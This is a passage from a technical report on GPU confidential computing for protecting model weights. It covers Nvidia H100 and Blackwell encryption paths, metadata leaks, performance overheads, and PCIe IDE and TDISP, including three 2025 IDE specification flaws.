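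A key also has a limit on how much data it should encrypt. AES never produces the same output for two different inputs under one key, whereas a random stream would sometimes repeat a block. After *s* blocks, an attacker's advantage in distinguishing AES output from a random stream is at most about s²/2¹²⁹, or about six in a trillion for a petabyte of data under one key. Loading a model once is therefore well within the limit, though a busy service that runs for months comes closer to it.

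Nvidia's early software for the H100 used a single session key. Nvidia told customers on its *nvTrust* page to restart the virtual machine when they reached the limits in the AES-GCM standard, to get a fresh key. It later added key rotation, which replaces keys during a session. Nvidia's *Confidential Computing definitions* set a minimum and a maximum for the rotation threshold, expressed as "attacker advantage".

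The August 2025 release did not support key rotation on Blackwell or in Protected PCIe mode. In that mode, NVIDIA warned, an attacker with physical or administrator access could quietly collect ciphertext and try to break it or the key. NVIDIA advised customers to decide how much risk they would accept. They could get new keys only by shutting down the CVM and starting it again.

### The Linux kernel's own bounce buffer

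Linux has an older mechanism, SWIOTLB, that people also call a bounce buffer. It is a general pool of memory for devices that cannot reach the memory that holds a program's data. In a CVM, the pool consists of shared pages, and the kernel copies data through it for disks and network cards.

SWIOTLB copies data but does not encrypt it. Gu and colleagues note that it relies on other software for encryption, usually LUKS for disks and TLS for network traffic.

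GPU transfers do not use this pool. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Nvidia's driver manages its own buffers in shared memory and encrypts the data itself. The company's program does not need to add its own encryption for the GPU.

### Six data paths on an H100

Weights and results are only part of the traffic. The driver also sends commands, manages the GPU's memory and receives error reports, and much of the software for these tasks is older than confidential mode. Gu and colleagues examined six data paths between a CVM and an H100. They concluded that confidential mode protects "bulk data, but not always the context around it":

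| Path | Content | What the host can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Remote procedure calls | Encrypted | Message headers, queue positions and addresses |
| Control transfers | Encrypted | Differences in timing |
| Memory faults | Encrypted | A pointer that moves with each fault |
| Unified memory | Encrypted, apart from signed set-up commands | SEC2's queue pointers and completion signals |
| Memory scrubbing | Signed but readable | The commands and their completion signals |
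| CUDA | Keys for encryption seen, but full path not observed | Not settled |

#### Remote procedure calls

The driver sends the GSP remote procedure calls for tasks such as setting up the GPU. The researchers intercepted every call and its response, and identified them using the codes of 1,588 commands in Nvidia's development kit. They also read the same shared memory from the hypervisor, as an attacker would.

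The contents of the calls were encrypted, but the structures around them were not. A table held its own address and, for each of the two queues, the addresses of the header and 63 entries, for a total of 129. The headers recorded which entries were in use, each message's sequence number, and the number of entries it filled. When a message filled more than one entry, that number was enough to identify the type of call with high accuracy. The researchers also showed that an attacker on the host could find the table in the CVM's memory.

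The host can write to these headers too. Gu and colleagues warn that a changed queue pointer could make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder calls, which would partly undermine the integrity of the computation, but they do not describe a successful attack of this kind. If the GSP checks each call against a message counter, as the copy engines do with their data, it should reject a repeated or reordered call, and the attacker would only stall the GPU. The researchers recommend encrypting the queue information as well.

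#### Control transfers

The driver can't write directly to the GPU's protected memory, so it moves small amounts of control data through the GSP. It places the encrypted data in shared memory, then sends the GSP a remote procedure call with the size, source and destination. To read data back, it has the GSP encrypt the data and place it in shared memory.

Gu and colleagues timed all 4,394 of these transfers over the life of a CVM, 453 reads and 3,941 writes. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took similar times because most of that time was the call's fixed overhead, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. An attacker who watched calls start and finish might therefore tell large transfers from small ones.

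This is a weak signal compared with a readable payload, since it only separates transfers into two broad size groups and doesn't reveal their contents. The researchers intercepted the transfers in the driver, so an attacker on the host might get less precise timings. They suggest making all transfers take the same time or adding random delays.

#### Memory faults

A memory fault occurs when a program on the GPU tries to use an address that is not available to it. Ordinarily, the GPU records the fault in a buffer that the driver can read. In confidential mode, that buffer is inside the CPR, so the GSP encrypts each record, copies it to shared memory and notifies the driver.

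To study this path, Gu and colleagues wrote a CUDA program that deliberately caused faults, then traced the fault records through the drivers. The records were encrypted and carried authentication tags. The only leak was a pointer that advances when a new record arrives, which the host can see through the GPU's registers. They consider the risk low because faults are rare.

That judgement suits programs that copy their data to the GPU before using them. But as Yang and colleagues explain, programs that use unified memory rely on faults in normal operation. When the GPU needs a page that is still in CPU memory, it raises a fault and the driver moves the page. For these programs, the pointer could show when the GPU requests data, although not which data.

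#### Unified memory

Unified memory gives the CPU and GPU a single set of addresses and moves pages between them automatically. In confidential mode, the driver encrypts and authenticates each page it moves. It also has to protect the commands sent to the copy engines, which are ordinarily stored in memory that both sides can access.

By putting the events in the drivers' logs in order, Gu and colleagues found that the GPU now keeps the copy engines' command queues inside the CPR, where the host can't change them. The driver can't write there either, so it needs another way to set up the queues:

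1. The driver sends SEC2 a fixed set of commands, signed but not encrypted.
2. SEC2 checks the signature and sets up 16 launch channels, each with a second channel that tracks its progress.
3. For each new task, the driver encrypts the commands and leaves them in shared memory.
4. A launch channel decrypts the commands into the CPR and starts them on a copy engine.
5. The GPU encrypts its completion signals, and the driver reads them from shared memory.

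The set-up commands contain no secrets, so leaving them readable does little harm. SEC2's queue pointers and completion signals are a weaker point. The driver neither encrypts nor signs them, so an attacker might direct SEC2 to different commands. SEC2 would still reject commands without a valid signature, so Gu and colleagues rate the weakness as an information leak and a partial loss of integrity.

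#### Memory scrubbing

To study the signed commands that tell SEC2 to wipe freed memory, the researchers intercepted calls to the signing function and traced them back to the driver's memory-management code.

The host cannot change these commands without invalidating the signature, but it can read them and see when the driver frees memory. It can also tamper with SEC2's completion signals, because SEC2 cannot encrypt its messages to the driver. A forged signal could lead the driver to treat memory as wiped when SEC2 had not wiped it. The damage should stay within the company's own CVM, because the GPU still has to reset before another customer can use it.

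#### The closed CUDA path

CUDA transfers the weights, but Nvidia does not publish the source code of CUDA's user-mode component. Gu and colleagues wrote a small program that allocated GPU memory, copied data and launched a computation. They used a modified version of OpenSSL to record each cryptographic operation.

CUDA requested the user-mode keys for SEC2 and the copy engines, which suggests that it encrypts traffic to both. The researchers identified five kinds of data that need protection:

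- the user's data, including model weights;
- the code that runs on the GPU;
- the arguments passed to that code;
- the settings for launching it;
- the command queues.

They infer that the copy engines carry the user's data and code in encrypted form. They suggest that SEC2 or a similar secure channel is involved for the three smaller items, but call this speculation.

The Blackwell benchmark supports the inference about bulk data. OpenSSL decrypted slightly more data than the GPU sent to the CVM, as expected if every result was encrypted. The benchmark measured only results returned by the GPU and does not show what form the smaller items are sent in.

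Nvidia writes in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Secure and Trustworthy AI* that all command buffers and GPU programs are encrypted and signed before they cross PCIe. Outside accounts disagree on how this happens. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes each launch as an encrypted call to the GSP, but Gu and colleagues found that only the kernel-mode driver talks to the GSP and that launches were not visible there. The difference may come from the GPU generation, since the benchmarking paper studied Blackwell and Gu and colleagues studied Hopper. Confirming how launch settings and arguments travel would require Nvidia's source code or a much deeper analysis of the closed software.

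#### Nvidia's response

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia's product security team, but their paper mentions no reply and no fix for the exposed queue information or the timing differences.

They did find one related change in newer drivers. The driver used to sign scrubbing commands with the same key as SEC2's other kernel-mode commands, but Nvidia has since given scrubbing its own signing and encryption keys. The driver does not yet use the encryption key, but the researchers suspect that Nvidia may intend it to hide the scrubbing commands. This would close that leak but leave SEC2's completion signals unprotected.

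## What the encrypted path costs in speed

Confidential mode slows a GPU's communication but barely affects its computation. Once the company's weights are in the compute protected region, the GPU reads them from unencrypted memory and multiplies them as it would on an ordinary server. Yang and colleagues found that computations on an H100 took 0.48% longer on average if the program did not use unified memory. (Programs that did use it ran 189 times slower, compared with about 5 times slower with confidential mode off, because encrypted pages had to move during the computation.) *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports a 0.12% difference in the time a B300 took to run a chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications.

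*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* gives the most detailed account of the remaining overhead, based on tests of a server with eight B200s and Intel TDX. The researchers work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential AI and so benefits from a low figure, but their method is careful. They ran each workload twice on the same server, disks and GPUs, changing only the GPU's mode and whether the virtual machine used TDX, so the results include the overhead of the host TEE. They also restarted the system between runs, because an early uncontrolled test had shown a 16% loss on a workload that actually loses 2%.

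### The cost of each byte

In the B200 study, transfers of a megabyte or more ran at about 10 GB/s (0.1 nanoseconds per byte). Encryption used about 77% of one CPU core. Adding threads did not increase the speed, which was 10.2 GB/s with one thread or four and fell to 5.4 GB/s with sixteen.

A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, has 140 GB of weights. Loading them over the encrypted link at 10 GB/s would take 14 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds over the unencrypted link at 51.6 GB/s. Encryption would therefore add about 11 seconds each time the service starts. Another test in the same study measured only 3.5 GB/s for the encrypted link, at which loading would take 40 seconds. The study doesn't explain the difference between the two encrypted speeds.

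Loading software can add far more time than this. Yin and Wang of Phala, another confidential-computing company, tested loaders for vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. The default loader took 287 seconds to load a 59 GiB model, while their own took 8.4 seconds. Confidential mode was on both times, so the comparison measures the difference between the loaders, not how much the mode slows loading.

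The faster loader spread the work over several CUDA contexts, which are separate sessions with the GPU. On a B300, one context received 11 GB/s and several processes together received 34 GB/s. The B200 study varied only the number of threads within one context, so its one-core limit seems to apply to each context.

Speed also depends on the CPU. Yang and colleagues measured 3.03 GB/s on a server where a single core could encrypt only 3.36 GB/s. Yin and Wang doubt that the cipher sets the limit on newer machines, because disabling their CPU's widest encryption instructions reduced bandwidth by only 3.4%. But encryption still needs the CPU's AES instructions, since disabling them all cut bandwidth from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s.

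The encryption overhead per byte matters most when a model does not fit in GPU memory. *PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested a model with 132 GB of weights on an H100 with 80 GB of memory, so parts of the model had to cross the link repeatedly. Confidential mode cut throughput by up to 88.2%.

PipeLLM uses pipelined encryption, which predicts the block the GPU will need next and encrypts it while the GPU is still working on the previous one. The message counters make this harder because each block needs the IV for its future place in the sequence, so a wrong guess can spoil every block encrypted after it. PipeLLM reduces this problem by reordering requests and sending dummy transfers that move the counter forward. Across the models tested, PipeLLM brought the speed loss below 19.6%.

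### The cost of each command

The CPU directs the GPU by submitting kernels, which are functions for the GPU to run (unrelated to the Linux kernel). A language model generates its answer one token, or fragment of a word, at a time. Each token takes a decode step, which can require hundreds of kernels.

In the B200 study, a submission took 3.45 microseconds with confidential mode off and 15.7 with it on, about 4.6 times as long. On a B300, Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found an increase from 7.4 to 26 microseconds, or about 3.5 times as long. They work for Tinfoil, which also sells confidential AI. On the older H100, Yang and colleagues measured an average increase of 1.42 times.

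For one GPU, the two costs give a rough estimate of the time that confidential mode adds:

added time ≈ N × 12 µs + D × 0.08 ns

Here *N* is the number of submissions and *D* is the number of bytes that cross PCIe. The 0.08 nanoseconds is the difference between the encrypted and unencrypted links. The estimate assumes that the CPU and GPU wait for each other, so a program that overlaps their work may lose less time.

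The B200 study tested the first term with a synthetic decode step of 36 layers. Each layer had five matrix multiplications, and one more produced the output, for 181 launches in all. The CPU either launched them one by one or started them with a single command as a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of kernels:

| How the CPU launched the step | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Ratio |
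|---|---|---|---|
| One kernel at a time | 2.64 ms | 6.36 ms | 2.41 |
| As one graph | 2.50 ms | 2.59 ms | 1.04 |

The graph removed nearly all of the penalty, which is strong evidence that the launches caused it. However, 181 launches at 12 microseconds each would add only 2.2 milliseconds, and the measured slowdown was 3.7 milliseconds, or 20.5 microseconds per launch.

Launch overhead may vary. The study gives a minimum of 12 microseconds but reports about 31 in an eight-GPU configuration. Some of the library calls may also have made more than one submission. The step also copied a token back to the CPU, but that probably added little. The study does not break down the remainder.

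Confidential mode added 2.28 milliseconds to each decode step in vLLM, which captures a step as several graphs rather than one. The study divides this delay by 12 microseconds to get about 185 submissions, and presents the match with vLLM's graph splits as confirmation of its model. But the same rule explained less than 60% of the slowdown in the simpler test, so the close match could be partly luck.

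### Copies that make the CPU wait

At the end of each decode step, the GPU sends the chosen token back to the CPU. Serving software normally requests this copy and prepares the next step while the copy runs. In confidential mode, the request can block the program until the copy is complete, leaving the GPU idle.

On an unpatched version of SGLang, another serving program, the B200 study measured a throughput loss of 34 to 39% for a small model. At the highest load, GPU utilization fell from 74% to 57% and power draw fell from 687 to 543 watts, as expected if the GPU sat idle more often. A model whose design rules out this overlap lost only about 2% of its throughput.

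The fix is to move the blocking copy to a separate worker thread so the main program can keep preparing work. With this and related patches, a third model lost less than 1% at every load tested. The largest loss among ten combinations of prompt and answer length was 6.5%.

Yin and Wang found that turning off the overlap with one vLLM setting recovered 57% of the loss on a B300. However, they trace nearly all of the loss to a different cause, 1,138 small copies to the GPU. They report that launching kernels one by one slowed their system equally in both modes.

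The B200 test contradicts them on launches, as do Verma and Drean, who found that running vLLM without graphs added 25 to 35 percentage points of overhead. The two explanations are easier to reconcile for software that already uses graphs, because graphs remove most of the launches and blocked copies can account for much of the remaining overhead.

### Traffic between GPUs

Splitting a model across Blackwell GPUs adds overhead from NVLink encryption. In the B200 study, this encryption reduced bulk copy speed by 11 to 18% and raised the delay of small writes from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The study reports a 10% slowdown for operations that combine results from all the GPUs, but the slowdown calculated from its bandwidth figures is 13 to 16%.

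How much speed a service loses depends on how often its GPUs exchange results. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer, and the GPUs add up their partial results throughout the computation. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss for one model, from about 3% to 1.5%, and kept 94% of the throughput. The loss also fell with longer answers, from 14.4% at 256 tokens to about 1% at 2,048, because the heaviest exchange happens while the model processes the prompt.

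Encryption causes only part of the slowdown. Verma and Drean found a fixed delay of 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange on Blackwell, and 9 to 13 even on Hopper, which sends NVLink traffic in plaintext. They suspect the GPU's closed firmware causes the delay. In confidential mode, Blackwell also loses multicast, a feature that lets the NVSwitch chips add up results for the GPUs, because the switches are outside Blackwell's trusted area and can't do arithmetic on ciphertext.

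### Total cost on Blackwell

The B200 study puts the total at about 1 to 3% for well-configured inference, 30 to 40% for poor configurations and 10 to 13% for training. Its individual results show how much depends on the set-up:

| Workload on B200s | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| One GPU, patched software and full graphs | Under 1% of throughput |
| Four GPUs, long answers | 1.5% of throughput |
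| Eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% of throughput |
| Eight GPUs, short answers | 14% of throughput |
| One GPU, unpatched software | 34–39% of throughput |
| Training on eight GPUs, two main set-ups | Steps 11–13% longer |
| Training on eight GPUs, dense model with 8-bit numbers | Steps 24% longer |

The study's range for training leaves out its own 8-bit result.

NVIDIA measured throughput losses of 1 to 7.5% on B300s with patched software. This supports the low figures for inference, though NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the result. Verma and Drean likewise found an overhead of about 1% with software adapted to confidential mode. With unmodified vLLM on eight B300s, the time between tokens rose by 49% under the heaviest load in one set of tests and by 118% for a single request. A company that runs standard software unmodified should expect results closer to these.

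Training results vary more. Verma and Drean measured throughput losses of 18 to 32% when adapting existing models on eight GPUs. The loss was largest for LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. It does less computation, so the fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the running time.

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a far worse result, with training on four GPUs 8.68 times slower on average. The GPUs in that study had to encrypt and check every message they exchanged. Sending fewer, larger messages cut the slowdown for the worst-affected model from 41.6 times to 3.03 times. Verma and Drean say that the one earlier study of several Hopper GPUs used emulated drivers, and they appear to mean this paper. The paper's figures are a poor guide to Blackwell because Blackwell has encryption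 hardware in NVLink.

### Why results on Hopper differ

Measured speed losses on single Hopper GPUs range from almost none to nearly 90%. The smallest losses come from models that stay in GPU memory. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found that the loss shrank as models grew and nearly vanished for a 70-billion-parameter model on an H100. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, used an H100 with an AMD host and found that the loss shrank with larger batches and longer prompts.

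At the other end, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, swapped several models in and out of one H100, which repeated a loading delay that the company would face only at start-up. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, kept one model loaded and still found a sizeable loss of speed.

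The studies do not all calculate losses in the same way. The table converts them to the share of ordinary throughput that confidential mode removes:

| Study | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | One model in GPU memory | Up to 9% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One small model in GPU memory | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One model under a steady stream of requests | 15–17% |
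| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | Several models swapped in and out | 31–41% |
| Tan and colleagues | One model too large for GPU memory | Up to 88% |

The amount of data crossing PCIe explains most of this spread, but not the result from Wang and colleagues. They did not profile the system, so the cause could be the serving software, the load or the cloud server. The larger of their two models reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and 40 without it. An operator who tested only at light load could therefore buy too few GPUs.

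### What direct access could remove

If the GPU could access the CVM's private memory by DMA over an encrypted PCIe link, the driver would not have to encrypt data in software or copy it through shared memory. Loading and swapping should then be much faster, and copies should no longer need to block the program.

The effect of direct access on submissions is harder to predict. Yang and colleagues profiled a kernel launch and found that the driver was allocating a bounce buffer, converting private pages to shared ones and calling the TDX module. Direct access should avoid the buffer allocation and the page conversion. The B200 study attributes the added time to the encrypted command channel, so some of the delay could remain if that channel is still used.

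Nobody has measured the gain, because Nvidia has yet to support direct access on its confidential GPUs, as *EnclaveX* (2026) notes.

NVLink encryption, the fixed delay between GPUs and the loss of multicast would all remain, because they affect traffic that does not use PCIe. Training would therefore gain little if the B200 study is right that the slowdown comes entirely from communication between GPUs. A patched service on a single GPU also has less than 1% left to recover. Services that swap models or run unmodified software would gain the most.

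## Encrypting the PCIe link with IDE

Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) is an optional PCIe feature in which hardware at each end of a connection encrypts packets and checks them for tampering. It uses AES-GCM, the same cipher that Nvidia's driver applies in software, with a 256-bit key and a 96-bit authentication tag. PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains PCIe, added IDE to the existing standard in 2021 and included it in PCIe 6.0. *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* (Solomon, 2023) describes IDE as a defence against skilled attackers with laboratory equipment and direct access to the server. Such attackers seemed very unlikely when companies ran their own data centres.

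For a GPU, the connection runs from the root port, where PCIe leaves the CPU, to the GPU's port. The ports encrypt packets as they pass through, so the driver does not have to use CPU time to encrypt them.

### What IDE hides and what it leaves visible

A PCIe packet has a header and, if it carries data, a payload. IDE encrypts the payload but leaves most of the header readable so that switches can route the packet. An authentication tag covers both. IDE also adds a short prefix that identifies the keys in use.

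| Part of the traffic | Encrypted | Authenticated | What a tap on the link reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | Yes | Yes | Its length |
| Header (packet type, length, sender, address) | No, apart from an option for part of the address | Yes | Nearly everything |
| IDE prefix (stream number, key set, T-bit) | No | Yes | Everything |
| Packets sent outside IDE | No | No | Everything |

Addresses can reveal a program's memory access pattern even if the data stay secret. PCIe 6.0 therefore added partial header encryption, which *Partial Header Encryption in Integrity and Data Encryption for PCIe* (Chhabriya, 2024) describes in detail. Its four settings encrypt the lowest 16, 24, 32 or 40 address bits in the header. At the lowest setting, an observer can still place each access within a 256-kilobyte region. At the highest, the region is 4 terabytes, which is more memory than many servers have.

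Both ends of the link must support the option. Intel (2023) rules it out for TDX Connect hosts in its guide for device makers, so an operator who taps the link to such a host could see the full addresses.

### Protecting one link or a path through a switch

IDE protects packets in two types of streams. A link stream covers the traffic between two directly connected ports. A selective stream runs between two ports that may have switches between them, and covers only packets that match certain device IDs and address ranges.

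Many servers put a PCIe switch between the CPU and several GPUs. If the operator protected each hop with a link stream, the switch would decrypt every packet and re-encrypt it for the next hop, so the company's weights would be in plaintext inside the switch. A selective stream passes through the switch unchanged, because only the root port and the GPU have its keys. Intel's architecture specification for TDX Connect (2025) uses selective streams to keep switches outside the trust boundary.

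Under TDX Connect, the configuration requests that the host uses to set up a device travel unencrypted, outside the stream. The device must therefore check for changes to its settings that could weaken the stream, and leave the secure state if it detects one.

### How the two ends get their keys

Each stream has separate keys for three kinds of packet: writes, which need no reply; requests that need one, such as reads; and the replies, called completions. PCIe allows some packets to overtake packets of another kind, so if all three kinds shared one message counter, the receiver would report tampering when packets had only been reordered. Each direction has its own three keys, so a stream has six.

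Intel's guide gives an example of how a host can set up a stream:

1. The hypervisor asks the TEE security manager (TSM), the trusted host component that manages link keys, to open an SPDM session with the device. On Intel servers, the TDX module does most of the TSM's work.
2. The TSM loads the six keys into the root port. It also sends them through the SPDM session to the device security manager (DSM), the trusted component inside the device.
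3. The TSM instructs the DSM to start using the keys, and activates the same keys in the root port.
4. Host software enables the stream on the device and then on the root port. The stream is now in its secure state.

The hypervisor carries the messages between the TSM and a mailbox on the device, but it cannot read the keys because the SPDM session encrypts them. CHIPS Alliance's *IDE_KM*, the documentation for an open-source implementation, shows that a key message includes the stream number, the direction, the kind of packet, the key and a starting value for the initialization vector.

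The TSM can replace the keys without stopping traffic because each port can hold a second set. It loads the new keys into both ports, then switches the receivers to them before the transmitters. A bit in the packet prefix identifies the set in use. Each receiver accepts packets encrypted with the old keys until the first packet encrypted with the new keys arrives, and then never uses the old keys again.

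Software support for IDE is less complete than the standard. *PCI/TSM* (Xu, 2026) proposed Linux support for TDX Connect's link encryption in March 2026. Tian (2026), replying to one of the patches, quotes Xu's note that the proposed code does not support key refresh. With that version, a long-running service would keep its original link keys until the host stopped the stream.

If an authentication tag or packet count is wrong, the stream enters an insecure state and its keys become invalid (Soni, 2021, *Verification of Integrity and Data Encryption(IDE) for PCIe Devices*). The receiver discards the packet and everything that follows on that stream. Someone who alters a packet can therefore stop the weight transfer, but the GPU will not accept the altered data.

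### What the T-bit marks

The prefix of each packet contains a trusted-traffic bit, or T-bit. A value of 1 means the packet came from inside a TEE, either from a CVM or from a device that a CVM has accepted. The authentication tag covers this bit, so an interposer cannot change a 0 to a 1 without causing the packet to fail the check.

On TDX Connect, the same encrypted stream can carry packets with a T-bit of 0 or 1, including the hypervisor's own traffic to the device, so encryption alone does not make a packet trusted. When a packet arrives from the device, the root port decrypts it and passes the T-bit to the IOMMU. Only packets with a T-bit of 1 can access private memory, and the IOMMU translates their addresses using tables that only the TDX module controls.

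The T-bit indicates whether a packet came from a trusted source, but not whether its destination is trusted. Intel calls this a known limitation and warns device makers not to put private and shared data in a common cache unless the cache labels each entry as private or shared, because the device could otherwise confuse the two.

### A bus analyser, a hostile switch and a hostile hypervisor

If the company's weights cross an IDE-protected link and the operator has attached a bus analyser to the GPU's slot, the analyser records encrypted payloads and readable headers. The operator can measure how much data the GPU receives and when, and may see the addresses, but cannot read the weights. Solomon says IDE also resists attempts to expose the keys by forcing the ports to send the same data repeatedly.

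Protection against a hostile switch depends on the type of stream. If the company's data travel in a selective stream, the switch can do little more than copy, delay or drop the ciphertext. If the two ports are set up for a direct connection and use a link stream, they will fail to establish a secure connection through a switch inserted between them. But a switch that legitimately forms one end of a link stream has the keys and can read everything sent over it.

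A hypervisor can bypass IDE's protection without breaking the encryption. IDE can work without a TSM, and a hypervisor that distributed the keys itself could give them to anyone. Even if a TSM keeps the keys secret, the hypervisor may still control the device's settings and decide which virtual machine uses it. It could direct a GPU to the wrong memory or assign it to a different customer, and the resulting packets would pass every IDE check because they came from the correct port.

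IDE protects data in transit but does not control which memory a device may access or which CVM the device belongs to. The T-bit lets the host separate trusted from untrusted traffic, and TDISP, the protocol for admitting devices to a CVM's trusted area, defines when a device may set that bit. The Linux kernel patch *Selective Stream IDE enumeration* describes IDE as both a standalone feature and a building block for TDISP.

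The hypervisor's role also differs between CPU makers. According to *Add IDE establishment helpers*, another Linux patch, Intel's TDX Connect sets up the root port's registers itself, while AMD's SEV-TIO leaves this to system software. AMD's design must therefore stay secure even if a hostile hypervisor sets those registers incorrectly.

### Three flaws in the specification

In December 2025, PCI-SIG disclosed three flaws in IDE that four Intel employees had found. The flaws are gaps in the specification, so a chip could follow it and still be vulnerable. According to the public descriptions, an attacker exploits the order or timing of packets to make a receiver accept the wrong data, without breaking AES-GCM.

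CVE-2025-9612, called Forbidden IDE Reordering, may allow an attacker on the link to reorder or replay encrypted packets without detection. The receiver could then use stale data, for example by reading a buffer before new results reach it. CERT/CC's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) attributes the flaw to a missing check at the receiving port. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) adds that the specification gave too little guidance on packet order and on keeping request tags unique.

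CVE-2025-9613, Completion Timeout Redirection, involves those request tags. A port attaches a tag to each read request, and the reply carries the same tag, which lets the port match them. If no reply arrives in time, the port stops waiting and may reuse the tag. The specification did not adequately restrict this reuse. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in PCI Express (PCIe) Base Specification documentation* (2025) explains that a late reply to the old request could therefore match the new one. The receiver would get the wrong data, and AMD warns that the data could end up in the wrong security context.

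Intel had warned of a similar problem in its 2023 device guide. It told device makers that a device recovering from an error must not reuse the tag of an unanswered request, and suggested waiting for the reply or a timeout, or resetting the device. The 2025 flaw shows that reusing a tag after a timeout is not always safe.

CVE-2025-9614, Delayed Posted Redirection, arises when a device moves from one trusted domain to another. Writes need no reply, so a write from the old domain may still be in transit after the move. The IDE specification gave too little guidance on clearing old packets and changing the keys before the switch. An old write could then take effect in the new domain, which might corrupt the next customer's data or expose the previous customer's. Intel's TDX Connect specification requires a device to finish or discard outstanding packets when a CVM releases it, but this may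 not catch a write that has already left the device and is delayed on the link. Changing the keys would make that write fail its integrity check.

#### Affected processors and corrections

The three flaws affect the same processors. Intel's security advisory (2025) lists Xeon 6 processors with P-cores and the Xeon 6700P-B and 6500P-B series. AMD says its EPYC 9005 and EPYC Embedded 9005 processors may be affected.

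PCI-SIG has drafted a correction called "IDE TLP Reordering Enhancement" (a TLP is a PCIe packet). It will become part of PCIe 6.5 and 7.1, and manufacturers can also apply it to PCIe 5 systems. CERT/CC tells manufacturers to follow the published erratum and users to install firmware updates. Intel provides separate guidance for each flaw. For the stale writes, it also recommends the first production release of TDX Connect, which it expected to ship with version 2.1 of the TDX module. AMD's bulletin listed no fix when it came out because the company was waiting for more details from PCI-SIG.

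CERT/CC lists NVIDIA as not affected by any of the three flaws, but gives no explanation. The listing covers only NVIDIA's products. If an NVIDIA GPU were connected by IDE to an affected Xeon or EPYC processor, the CPU's end of the link could still be vulnerable. Current bounce-buffer transfers do not depend on IDE, because the driver and the GPU check every message themselves.

#### Why the severity ratings differ

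Intel and AMD rate all three flaws as low severity, with a score of 1.8 out of 10 under version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Other organisations give medium ratings under version 3.1. All the ratings with published details assume the same small loss of confidentiality and integrity, but they make different assumptions about the attacker:

| Source of the rating | Flaw | CVSS 3.1 score | Attacker's access | Difficulty | Privileges needed |
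|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | All three | 3.0 | Local | High | High |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | CVE-2025-9612 | 5.1 | Local | Low | None |
| Positive Technologies | CVE-2025-9614 | 6.5 | Network | Low | None |

MITRE's *CVE-2025-9612* (2025), the official record of the flaw, includes CISA's rating and reports no known exploitation. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-50219 · Unknown · Pci Express (Pcie) Ide* (2025) assumes that an attacker could work over a network, which is hard to reconcile with CERT/CC's account that the attacker needs physical or low-level access to the PCIe interface. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9613* (2025) also gives a score of 6.5, for the reused tag.

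Intel's assumptions are more realistic, but its score is a poor measure of the risk to the company with the secret weights. CVSS lowers a score when an attacker needs high privileges, since few people normally have them. But the operator of a rented server already has those privileges, and confidential computing is supposed to protect against that operator. Removing the privilege requirement from Intel's CVSS 3.1 calculation would raise the score from 3.0 to 4.0. PCI-SIG warns that an adversary could "breach isolation between trusted execution environments" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

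### IDE compared with the driver's encryption

The main difference between IDE and a bounce buffer is where the encryption ends:

| | Driver's encryption with a bounce buffer | IDE |
|---|---|---|
| Where plaintext appears | The CVM's private memory and the GPU's protected region | Inside the CPU from the root port inwards, and inside the GPU from its port inwards |
| Who holds the keys | The driver in the CVM, and the GPU | The TSM and root port on the host, and the DSM and port on the device |
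| What is encrypted | Data and commands that the driver or GPU chooses to encrypt | The payload of every packet in the stream |
| What metadata remains visible | Packet headers and timing on the link; queue positions and some commands in shared memory | Packet headers and timing on the link |

With IDE, a bus analyser could no longer read some of the details that Gu and colleagues found exposed on the H100, such as the commands for wiping memory. A hypervisor could still read them if the driver kept placing them in shared memory, because the root port decrypts each packet before the CPU writes its payload to memory. For the same reason, the driver must keep encrypting the weights as long as they pass through shared memory.

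Moving the encryption into hardware also means that the CVM no longer controls the keys. With TDX Connect, the TDX module manages them, and all separately assignable parts of a device share one default stream. If two CVMs used parts of the same device, their traffic would use the same link keys, and the host and the device would have to keep each CVM's traffic separate.

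## Admitting a device to private memory with TDISP

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), part of the PCIe standard, defines how a CVM accepts a device into its trusted area. An accepted device can use DMA to access the CVM's private memory, so a GPU could read the company's weights directly from the pages where the CVM decrypted them. TDISP adds rules to IDE's link encryption about which CVM owns the device, which settings the hypervisor may still change, and when the device may set the T-bit.

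A CVM accepts an interface, which can be only part of a card. A network card, for example, can present itself to the server as many separate devices, so that each virtual machine gets its own. AMD's white paper on SEV-TIO (2023) describes an arrangement in which the host's driver keeps control of the card's main function and the CVMs receive virtual functions. Each interface goes through TDISP separately. Nvidia's confidential mode gives a CVM the whole GPU, so the interface is in effect the GPU.

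### The managers at each end of the link

The TEE security manager (TSM) manages the link keys, controls the host hardware that isolates CVMs from the hypervisor, and binds each interface to one CVM. The device security manager (DSM) tracks the state of each interface, locks its settings and reports them.

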